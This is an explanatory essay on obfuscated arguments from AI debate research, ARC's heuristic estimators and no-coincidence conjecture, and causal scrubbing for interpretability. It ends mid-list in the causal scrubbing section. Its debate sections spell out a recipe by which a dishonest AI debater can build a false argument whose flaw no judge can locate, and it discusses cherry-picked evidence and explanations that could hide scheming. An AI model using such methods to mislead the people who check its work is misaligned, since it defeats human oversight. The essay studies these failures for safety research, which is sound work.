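# Obfuscated arguments beyond debate: checking AI-written research, proofs and explanations

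## The problem found in debate experiments, 2018–2020

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion. It contains a few flawed steps that nobody can find with a feasible amount of work, and a judge cannot tell it from a sound argument. The term comes from research on AI debate, a proposed training scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested the scheme with people playing the AI systems. They found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often produce an argument that both debaters knew was flawed, although neither could say where the flaw was.

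The judge is whoever must accept or reject an argument, either a person or an AI system weaker than the one that wrote it. Readers outside debate also have this role. AI systems now write research reports, mathematical proofs and explanations of how other AI systems work, and much of this output is too long or too technical for its readers to check in full. Researchers encountered the problem in practice in debate, where it is easiest to see how an obfuscated argument arises.

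### Debate and the single path

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate to address a limit on human feedback. People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot do it themselves, by judging the system's attempts. Neither method works when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a human to notice. In a debate, a second system points the flaw out. If the objection is itself flawed, the first system can reply, and so on until the dispute comes down to something the human can settle.

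In the game Irving and colleagues defined, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other side's loss. The judge's verdicts over many games train the system, which can then answer questions without holding a debate. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as empirical. Their own test used images of handwritten digits. Two programs revealed six pixels to a judge program that could not see the rest, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% after a debate. The game was small enough for a search program to play well, so the test could not show what happens when a question is too hard for the debaters.

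Their everyday example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete case for either place would be far longer, and one can picture it as a tree with the answer at the top. Each claim branches into subclaims that together should establish it, a step researchers call decomposition. The branches end in leaves, which are statements simple enough to judge on their own.

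A debate follows only one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. In 2018, researchers hoped that checking this path could replace checking the whole tree, because each debater steers towards the weakest point in the other's argument, including any false step. If a debater's opponent chose the path and the leaf still turns out to be true, the judge has some reason to trust the branches that the debate didn't visit.

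Counting prime numbers shows how much work this could save. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2^1000, a number of about 300 digits, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that half the same way, and Bob chooses again. After about 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge has only had to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

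Bob, however, must know in every round which half contains the error. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cited would need on the order of 2^500 steps for a range of this size, far more than any computer could perform. Their mathematical model assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and so can find the error, and that the judge is a fast algorithm that makes no errors. *AI safety via debate* lists this simplification among the matters for future work.

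### Physics debates between people

The human experiments began in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described the design early in 2020. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team took its questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles require careful conceptual thinking but little calculation. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

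Early debates fell short for reasons that had little to do with hidden flaws. In free text, the dishonest debater dodged questions, changed the subject and stalled, and results stayed unreliable even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour. In response, the team required debaters to give two to four supporting claims at a time, and the debate then focused on one disputed claim. Debaters could still exploit ambiguity, for example by using "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one place and the ice alone in another, as it suited them. In principle, cross-examination addresses this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point, which cannot know which meaning will later be convenient. People cannot be copied, so the human debaters approximated the rule by going back and replaying parts of the debate.

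One difficulty remained, which Barnes ran into while arguing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe should have higher pressure and squirt its water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not point to the mistake. The rules at the time presumed an argument correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. The judge could instead have weighed the perpetual motion argument against the Bernoulli argument, but Barnes and colleagues wanted verdicts to depend on one very small claim. They doubted that judges could compare two large arguments in a field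 they did not understand.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for three of them: an iceberg problem, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node holds a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below it should together imply its own dishonest answer. A flaw is a node whose dishonest answer does not follow from those below it or is obviously worse than the honest one. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees short of checking every node, and at the early branch points they could not tell which half contained it.

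Barnes and Christiano also looked for a feature that would let a judge recognise and reject obfuscated arguments. A dishonest argument of this kind differs from the reasoning behind any of its author's beliefs, but so does many an honest expert's argument, because the expert may have relied on trained intuition and must now spell out for a layperson the steps it skipped. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on many steps all being right. One honest argument tree had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was worked out. The widest disagreement at any of its leaves was about 100% against 96%, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater at the leaves, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

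These results do not measure how often the problem arises. The experiments used real judges, and after inattentive online workers gave poor verdicts, the team accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. But the experiments had no comparison group, no count of successes, and no test in which independent experts searched the trees for flaws. When a reader asked beneath the post about such a test, the reply was "Not systematically." In an April 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could get good at producing them. Some of the arguments about mechanics, a subject she knew, looked a little suspicious to her, but in quantum physics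 she would have had no idea what a reasonable line of argument looks like.

Competent people trying to break their own debate scheme believed they could do so repeatedly in one domain, physics puzzles. This evidence is enough to establish that the problem is real, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or whether physics puzzles are unusually susceptible to obfuscated arguments.

### A number that nobody can factor

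Barnes and Christiano illustrated the structure with RSA-2048, a very large published number that is the product of two primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but quick tests can show that the number is composite, and therefore has smaller factors, without finding them.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, runs a primality test, and supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never errs when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater says that there are no such factors and also argues in two steps, claiming that no prime factor is smaller than a number X and that none is larger. He chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the error is equally likely to be in either claim.

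The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but she cannot say which, since anyone who could reliably make that choice over ever narrower ranges could factor the number. She can only say that the argument must fail somewhere. The dishonest debater can copy her word for word, claiming that the proof behind the test contains an error he cannot find. As the debate goes down either tree, it reaches a statement that one side asserts and the other side calls very probably right. That statement is always true in the honest tree and almost always true in the dishonest one, with a rare exception when the path happens to hit a factor.

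Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look quite different. An honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failure to find a mistake supports the proof but is weak evidence about the factoring claims. The proof is also short enough to check in full, as Barnes more or less conceded in the interview. The physics trees worried them more because they could find no similar explanation that a judge would follow.

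### How to build one

An author can write an argument like this without knowing where its error will end up. Barnes and colleagues had already described one method, using a counting game like the one about primes. Both debaters know the true total for a long range, but they can count exactly only over short stretches and must estimate in between. The dishonest debater slightly overstates the total, estimates each half, and adds half of the discrepancy to each estimate. He does the same at every later split. Both figures are slightly high but within the error of his opponent's own estimates, so she has to guess. If the total is too high by 8 and the debaters reach a stretch they can count after ten splits, the expected excess in that stretch is 8/1,024, so the claim that the judge checks will very likely be correct.

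The December 2020 recipe does something similar with ordinary claims. A debater defending an answer, true or not, finds a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must help support the answer once granted, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and applies the recipe to each of those two claims.

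An opponent would attack a subclaim that is almost surely false, and would attack the inference drawn from one that is almost surely true. When the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true, she has no reason to prefer either attack. After many rounds, the author is either defending something true or has accumulated substantial false claims that nobody has challenged, from which a false answer follows easily.

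Barnes and Christiano gave a version in formal logic in which one can count the flaws. Let F be the false claim to defend, and write "A ⇒ F" for "if A then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. Choose a statement A with a 50% chance of being true and claim:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Exactly one of these is false: (1) if A is false, (2) if A is true. Now choose two more such statements, B and C, to defend the two claims. The argument for (1) becomes:

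- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

The argument for (2) has the same shape:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

If A is true, (1.1) and (1.2) both hold, and the error is in (2.1) when C is true and in (2.2) when C is false. If A is false, (2.1) and (2.2) both hold, and the error is in (1.1) when B is true and in (1.2) when B is false. Exactly one of the four statements is therefore false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The extra "B ⇒ A" keeps a false B from adding a second flaw where A is true, which would happen if the author defended (1) with plain "B" and "B ⇒ A". A true claim splits into two true claims and a false claim splits into one true and one false, so the number of flaws stays at one however deep the tree goes.

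At depth 20 the tree has 1,048,576 (2^20) leaves, one of which is false. A debate that follows a single path, guessing blindly at each fork, reaches that leaf about once in a million tries. A judge who gives up on debate and checks 1,000 leaves at random finds it about 0.1% of the time. In the other 99.9% of cases the judge sees 1,000 true statements, just as they would with a sound argument of the same size. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check half the leaves. The example is idealised, since it assumes an endless supply of even-odds statements and a judge who can settle any single leaf, but the arithmetic does not depend on the subject.

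### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a rough measure of what was lost. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes astronomically long. Here, "moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NEXP is larger, and contains problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be astronomically long. MA, which is believed to be far smaller, contains problems where a "yes" answer has a proof of moderate length that a quick procedure using random choices can check with only a small chance of error.

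The 2018 theorem showed that with a quick judge and perfect play by the debaters, the right answer wins for any problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP. Both results need debaters who can find any flaw in any argument, however large. Barnes and Christiano concluded that without this ability, debaters who can themselves only do quick computations can be trusted only on conclusions in MA. When the honest debater can only guess where to look, the judge learns nothing from an unchecked branch and can rely only on steps that somebody has gone through, so the whole argument must be short enough for a debater to write out. Debate then adds little, because both debaters could write down their full arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read every line.

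Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the theoretical point years earlier. They added the observation that debaters could create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, without anything that looked like cryptography. They had no fix for the problem. Later work, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), has proposed protocols meant to avoid it, though *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treated it as the main way a debate protocol could fail.

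Barnes and Christiano thought the restriction to MA had caused real trouble in their human debates, and their explanation is persuasive. An expert can justifiably be 90% sure of far more things than she can prove to a layperson with the same confidence, if the layperson has to be able to verify each step. Her concepts compress the reasoning, and she trusts them because of her experience with many cases. The argument becomes enormous when she unpacks it into lay terms, and its structure no longer matches the concepts that would have helped her spot a mistake.

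Two kinds of argument avoid this problem: those small enough for random checking to find a single flaw, and those whose conclusions hold unless a sizable share of their steps are false. If a conclusion could be wrong only when at least 1% of the leaves were false, 1,000 random checks of an argument for a wrong conclusion would find a false leaf more than 99.99% of the time, whether the tree had a thousand leaves or a billion. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

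The same problem affects iterated amplification, a scheme related to debate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a process in which a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to predict the team's answer, and the cycle repeats. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. According to a brief reply beneath the 2020 post, a decomposition like this, which gives a wrong answer, cannot always be distinguished from a good one that gives a right answer without expanding it completely.

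### Four conditions, and two neighbouring cases

The description that Barnes and Christiano gave comes down to four conditions:

1. Other grounds show that the conclusion is wrong.
2. Few steps are flawed among many.
3. Nobody can feasibly locate the flawed steps, and that includes the author.
4. The judge cannot tell the argument from a sound one.

The last condition matters because an honest debater who cannot find the flaw may still win if she can persuade the judge that a flaw would have been easy to find in her own argument and hard to find in her opponent's. Barnes and Christiano named three ways in which this can fail: it may not be true, she may not know whether it is true, or she may know it only from long experience that she cannot convey. The RSA-2048 argument probably does not meet this condition, because the difference between its two sides is simple to explain. The Bernoulli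 argument falls short for a different reason. It had only a few steps, and Barnes could not find the mistake because she did not understand that piece of physics well enough. In the judgement of the people who built them, the physics trees of 2020 come closest to meeting all four conditions.

If a liar knows where the flaw in her argument is, the argument fails the third condition, and debate has tools against it. One, as Barnes explained to Filan, is a rule that a debater must give up a small part of her score to choose where the debate goes next. A debater who knows of a real mistake can steer towards it and win those points back when she gets there, while a debater who is bluffing keeps losing points without ever reaching one. The 2018 proposal also suggested giving each system access to the other's internal states, which Irving and colleagues expected to make intentional lies "trivial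 to discover if not to refute". These tools don't help against an obfuscated argument, because no one knows where the flaw is. When Barnes played both sides of the Bernoulli debate, the honest debater had complete access to the dishonest debater's thoughts and was no better off.

An ordinary mistake that nobody suspects does not meet the first condition. Barnes and Christiano supported their case by mentioning that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years. But as long as no one had independent reason to doubt the theorem, no one had a reason to look for the error. A fresh reader with enough time might have found it, so more checking is a sensible remedy. Such a proof can become closer to an obfuscated argument if someone produces a counterexample to the theorem and the experts, who now know that a step must be wrong, still cannot say which.

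## Heuristic arguments and selective evidence, from 2022

An obfuscated argument has at least one false step, but a reader can also reach a wrong conclusion from statements that are all true if someone else has chosen which ones to show. Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2020 report with Barnes, encountered this problem in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. He and his colleagues wanted a way to reason about neural networks that was less demanding than mathematical proof, and they found that it allowed errors from selective evidence, which proofs rule out.

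### From proofs to estimates

Developers learn how a large neural network behaves mainly by running it on many examples. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, named three things this method handles badly: failures too rare to turn up in testing, behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input, and answers a network gives for an unexpected reason. The two main alternatives were interpretability and formal verification. Interpretability tries to help people understand what happens inside a network, but nobody knows whether every network works in a way people can understand. Formal verification tries to prove things about the network, but the three researchers doubted there was good reason to expect proofs even for very simple properties of very small networks.

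They proposed a third option, the heuristic argument, which supports an estimate without proving it. A computer would process such an argument as mechanically as it checks a proof, but further considerations could overturn its conclusion.

Mathematicians already argue this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Around ten billion, about one number in 23 is prime. If x being prime did not affect the chance that x + 2 is prime, about one number in 530 would begin a twin pair. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, because a proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern that might make them run out. The estimate can account only for patterns that people have noticed so far, and correcting for all of them raises it by about 30%.

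The estimate relies on the presumption of independence: if nothing suggests that two quantities are related, the expected value of their product is taken to be the product of their expected values. Terence Tao described the same rule in 2012 as a "basic heuristic". It can fail completely. For pairs of neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1, it gives the same estimate as for twin primes and predicts infinitely many prime pairs with probability 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbours is even. The probability given by a heuristic argument accounts for bad luck but not for a relationship that everyone has overlooked.

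Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, which they called a heuristic estimator, that would do this reasoning by fixed rules. It would take in a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and always return a number, even if the set was empty. A proof verifier, by comparison, takes in a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. The estimator would not look for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimates would depend on the arguments people gave it.

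*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Given no arguments, the estimator counts each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, and returns 90. A proof that the digit for the square root of 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for 102 is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

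Nobody has yet written down a satisfactory estimator for the full range of heuristic arguments. According to the 2022 paper, an estimator should return constants unchanged, treat sums consistently, respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, ignore the order and repetition of arguments, and presume independence by default. The three researchers knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Their best attempt can give a negative estimate for the average of a squared number, even though that average can't be negative. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If nobody has computed the covariance of X with Z, their method takes it to be 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2.

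### True statements and a wrong estimate

A valid heuristic argument can lead a reader away from the truth, whereas a valid proof brings the reader closer to it no matter who supplies it. Christiano and colleagues explained this with sums of terms whose signs are unpredictable. For example, a sum of 100 terms, fifty of them +1 and fifty −1, equals 0. An estimator that knows neither the terms nor how many have each sign counts every unknown term as 0, so its estimate is 0. An advocate who wants a high estimate works out all the terms, then submits fifty arguments, each a correct calculation of one term that equals +1. The estimate rises to 50. The terms are unrelated, so the estimator has no reason to change its guess about the other fifty. A reader who took the fifty as typical of the rest would guess 100, which is even further from the true total.

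Letting an opponent submit arguments for the other side solves the problem in this example, since the opponent can reveal the fifty terms that equal −1. But Christiano and his co-authors found sums for which debate fails. Suppose each term has a one-in-three chance of being +2 and is otherwise −1, so that the average term is still 0, and each argument reveals one term. The advocate for a high figure now adds 2 on each turn, while her opponent subtracts only 1. With 100 terms of +2 and 200 of −1, the true total is 0, but the estimate is 50 after fifty turns each and 100 after a hundred turns each. The opponent can bring it back to 0 only after the advocate has run out of +2 terms.

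In the version they analysed, the sum is infinite and its terms shrink slowly, so she never runs out of evidence. The estimate grows without limit, although the true sum is finite. Neither debater says anything false, and the opponent loses because his evidence comes in smaller pieces. Knowing firm upper and lower limits does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, the quantity must lie between −1 and 1, but true arguments can still drive the estimate close to one end and then the other, over and over, whatever the right answer is.

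They advised taking into account how the arguments were chosen. If an advocate picked an argument because it gives the highest estimate, her lack of a stronger one is also evidence. The kind of estimator they defined cannot use this evidence, because it receives the arguments without information about where they came from. They still thought its output was a reasonable belief when nobody had cherry-picked the arguments, and they suspected that the failures were limited to badly behaved quantities like the slowly shrinking sum. They wrote that their goal would be impossible if a subtler version of the problem turned up for ordinary quantities.

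That goal includes a test for resistance to misleading arguments. For each convincing informal argument, such as the one about twin primes, there should be a formal version that makes the estimator return the right figure. Adding any other arguments should then leave that figure roughly unchanged. The test sets a requirement for a future estimator but doesn't explain how to build one.

The 2024 paper adds consistency conditions, all based on the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The condition called iterated estimation says that if Π′ is a part of Π, then

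G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimator returns 90 before it is given the proof about √101, so its estimate at that point of what it will return afterwards must also be 90. A reasoner who expects new evidence to raise her estimate should raise it now. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates not help predict its error on Y. If they did, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of one of them.

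These conditions do not stop an advocate from selecting evidence. In the 100-term example, an estimator can satisfy iterated estimation and still return 50. Before it is given any values, it estimates that its output after receiving those fifty terms will be 0, as the condition requires. The estimate becomes 50 because the advocate looked at the values before she chose the terms. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about its own output as a special case. They therefore tried an outside standard, which requires errors to average zero over a known range of problems. They proved that a standard of this kind can be #P-hard to meet with a simple type of estimator when the problem is to estimate the average product of several related random quantities. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions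 to an arbitrary logic puzzle.

Selective evidence meets only some of the four conditions for an obfuscated argument. The judge cannot tell the advocate's fifty calculations from an honest expert's account of a sum that really is 50, with 75 terms of +1 and 25 of −1. Checking the calculations won't reveal a false one, because they are all correct. The estimate is wrong because the advocate left terms out and the default counts missing terms as 0. Other evidence, such as a random sample of the terms, may show the error. The advocate knows exactly what she left out, and her opponent knows what kind of thing to look for, even if he needs a long time to present it. The judge's best defence is to find out how she chose her evidence, or to have someone else draw a sample.

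Christiano, Neyman and Xu discuss debate only as a possible solution to cherry-picking. They do not connect their result to obfuscated arguments, and their reference list omits all work on AI debate, including the report Christiano wrote two years earlier.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic estimates also go wrong without an advocate, when two quantities are related and nobody has noticed. One example in the 2022 paper is Fermat's equation for cubes, a³ + b³ = c³. Under the presumption of independence, whole-number solutions should exist but be very rare, with about three for a and b up to a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. Solutions are not independent, because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Since there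 are no small solutions, there can be none at all, and the estimated chance of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

Until someone noticed the identity, this heuristic argument resembled an obfuscated argument more closely than cherry-picked evidence does. It presumed independence a great many times, a search gave some reason to doubt its conclusion, and it was not obvious which presumption had failed. But mathematicians did find the fault. Christiano and colleagues believed that such faults are usually found, and that thoroughly investigating an unexplained numerical pattern would very likely produce a heuristic explanation within months or perhaps years. This was their impression of mathematical practice, which they had not tested systematically. Their example of a puzzling pattern, Chebyshev's observation in 1853 that primes leave remainder 3 slightly more often than remainder 1 when divided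 by 4, went without a recognised explanation for decades.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has stated the underlying belief as a principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs something like this to be true. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that for ARC's approach to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour of a network must have an explanation. In 2025, Eric Neyman proposed a precise version of the principle for a restricted setting in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

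He considers reversible circuits, which are fixed sequences of simple operations on bits where different inputs always give different outputs. A random circuit has 3n wires and n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes in three bits and puts out three, using one of the 40,320 possible reversible rules, chosen at random. The wires into each gate are also random.

Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, which takes in a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

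- for every circuit C with property P, there is some π, no longer than a fixed power of the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

A short count shows why the property would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of them has a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is

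(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, a little over a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so the expected number of hits is about 1,024. The chance of no hits is about 1 in 10^445.

Some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The advice string would point out that kind of structure, and under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that a short string can convey. Neyman's first attempt was about circuits that output 1 on every input, but its verifier could have run the circuit on a few random inputs and needed no explanation. In the final version, sampling doesn't help for large circuits, because for n = 100 only about one random trial in 10^30 would produce a hit.

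Neyman allowed the verifier to be wrong about 1% of random circuits because the conjecture would otherwise be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly says that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false. The allowance has a drawback, which Neyman illustrated with a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. By the same kind of count, such a circuit has about a 37% chance of having the property. If it does, there may be nothing else in its structure that explains why. Because the verifier has to accept every circuit that has the property, it will probably also accept circuits of this shape that lack it.

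The conjecture therefore offers strong completeness, since every true claim has an explanation that the verifier accepts, but its soundness holds only for most random circuits. An AI system trying to get a false claim accepted would choose its circuit deliberately, so the soundness guarantee may not apply.

There is little evidence about the conjecture so far. Neyman reported that in experiments with small circuits, the ones with the property had very obvious structure that explained it. Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, wrote that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits did not behave as the count assumes. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* contains a proof that, given one further plausible assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Neyman expects that nobody could prove the conjecture from the standard axioms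 of mathematics even if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out a fluke. He thought researchers might still find a particular verifier that probably works.

### An explanation that nobody can find

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a suitable π exists, and doesn't limit the work needed to find it. For example, a single multiplication would confirm the two prime factors of RSA-2048, the number from the 2020 report, but nobody can feasibly find them.

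Cryptography can hide a circuit's structure in the same way. Someone could take a simple circuit that always outputs 1 and scramble its description without changing what it does. They could then explain why the scrambled circuit always outputs 1 by revealing the original and the steps of the scrambling. Anyone with only the scrambled version would have to unscramble it first, which good cryptography makes infeasible.

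The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided ARC's plan into formalising heuristic arguments, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. ARC's researchers had some intuition for why the formalising and the checking should be possible, but none for finding explanations, which they called the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

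They hope neural networks are easier to explain than scrambled circuits because training builds a network gradually. A second program could learn the explanation step by step as the network's structure forms. This hope is separate from the conjecture, which concerns circuits of any origin.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he wrote that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plan and had probably misrepresented parts of it. Several of his objections concern what an explanation may leave out.

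Some facts about a network have no deeper explanation. A language model puts "Obama" after "Barack" because people write that way, and any explanation of the model has to take this as given. But if an explanation can take some regularities as given, it might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, and that regularity could hide deception. ARC would therefore need to separate facts that need an explanation from facts that don't, and Matolcsi did not see where to draw the line.

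His second worry was the amount of computation needed to explain everything. An algorithm with limited computing power has to choose which behaviours to work on explaining, and he thought that choosing well was both essential and extremely hard. One reader replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, because a network somehow learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find what helps the network perform. An explanation has to cover scheming even when scheming doesn't affect performance, while ignoring countless other irrelevant details.

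He also asked how to explain a system's success when it depends on outside tools such as the internet, or on people and other AI systems it has recruited. If the explanation is only that these helpers pursue the goals the system gave them, it cannot establish whether they do so by legitimate means.

In an early reply, an ARC researcher conceded that the problem of unexplained regularities would arise in any realistic use, because developers train every relevant model on real-world data. A much longer reply in 2026 made the stronger claim that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and takes as given only facts about the data that come from outside it. For example, ARC wants to predict from a chess program's internal workings how much losing its queen lowers its chances against a particular opponent, more accurately than playing out games would.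 On this view, "Barack Obama" is a simple fact about the data, but "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not take it as given.

The reply also dropped the idea of rationing effort among behaviours. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC now hopes for a single explanation of about the same size, learned during training, that would help answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would handle unimportant details with its own computing time, though a very specific question might still need some extra advice. The reply largely accepted Matolcsi's point that a well-aligned system could still be unsure whether the AI systems it builds are aligned.

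These answers are clearer than the position Matolcsi criticised, and they would make it much harder for an explanation to leave out the part that matters. But they depend on abilities ARC does not yet have. The researcher who wrote the long reply said the changes make the programme look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. If ARC cannot explain networks in well-defined computational settings, the rest of the answer will not help.

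### Estimates that compete with sampling

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked toward a numerical target, which the search for explanations had lacked. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can, where sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's matching sampling principle as the conjecture that anything that can be estimated by sampling can be estimated at least as well by an algorithm that works from the network's structure.

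The gains could be enormous for rare events. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of ARC's post, reproduces an example in which a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Seeing it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately from about three million runs and multiply the results.

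The estimate of one in 10^18 depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true risk would be one in a million. All three separate estimates could be correct and the final figure would still be too low by a factor of a trillion, because it left out the connection between the conditions.

Where sampling is practical, it can guard against selective evidence because no advocate chooses the sample. A random sample of 40 terms from the 100-term sum would typically give an estimate within about 12 of the true total of 0, which would cast serious doubt on a claim that the total is 50. No feasible sample would reveal the mistake for an event as rare as the three-part catastrophe, and ARC most wants estimates based on structure in such cases.

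By 2026 the Alignment Research Center had developed fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems it could express as averages of random products. It also launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for simple layered networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they contain no learned structure to explain, nor any learned behaviour that could be hidden. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what the plan still needs before it could help with alignment, including a way to handle real-world inputs, such as those ChatGPT receives, and a precise definition of the behaviour to reward.

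## Explanations of what a neural network computes, from 2022

While ARC was looking for general rules for judging arguments about neural networks, researchers in mechanistic interpretability were already writing explanations of particular networks and had to decide which to believe. They study a network's internal numbers to work out what procedure it follows. Their explanations pick out the parts that matter and treat the rest as noise. Like a heuristic argument, such an explanation can fail when parts that researchers assumed were unrelated turn out to be connected.

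In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, introduced a mechanical test for explanations of what a neural network computes. Until then, researchers had mostly devised a new check for each explanation, such as deleting the parts of the network that supposedly mattered to see whether it performed worse. To judge the result, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the network in depth.

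### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

In causal scrubbing, an explanation consists of two diagrams and a matching between them. One diagram shows the network's actual computation and which parts feed into which. The other shows a simpler computation in steps a person can understand. The matching links each of those steps to a part of the network, and any unmatched part counts as irrelevant.

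The Redwood Research team illustrated this with a small network that takes in three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either test succeeded. The third number and part C do not matter. If the explanation is right, running the network on (5, 6, 7) but giving part A the activation (the internal values) it had on (8, 0, 4) should not harm performance, since the first number is above 3 both times. Replacing C's activation with the one it had on any other input should not harm performance either.

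Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run:

1. Choose an input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each important part that feeds into the output, choose a random input on which the matching step gives the same result as on the original input.
3. For the unimportant parts, choose any input at random.
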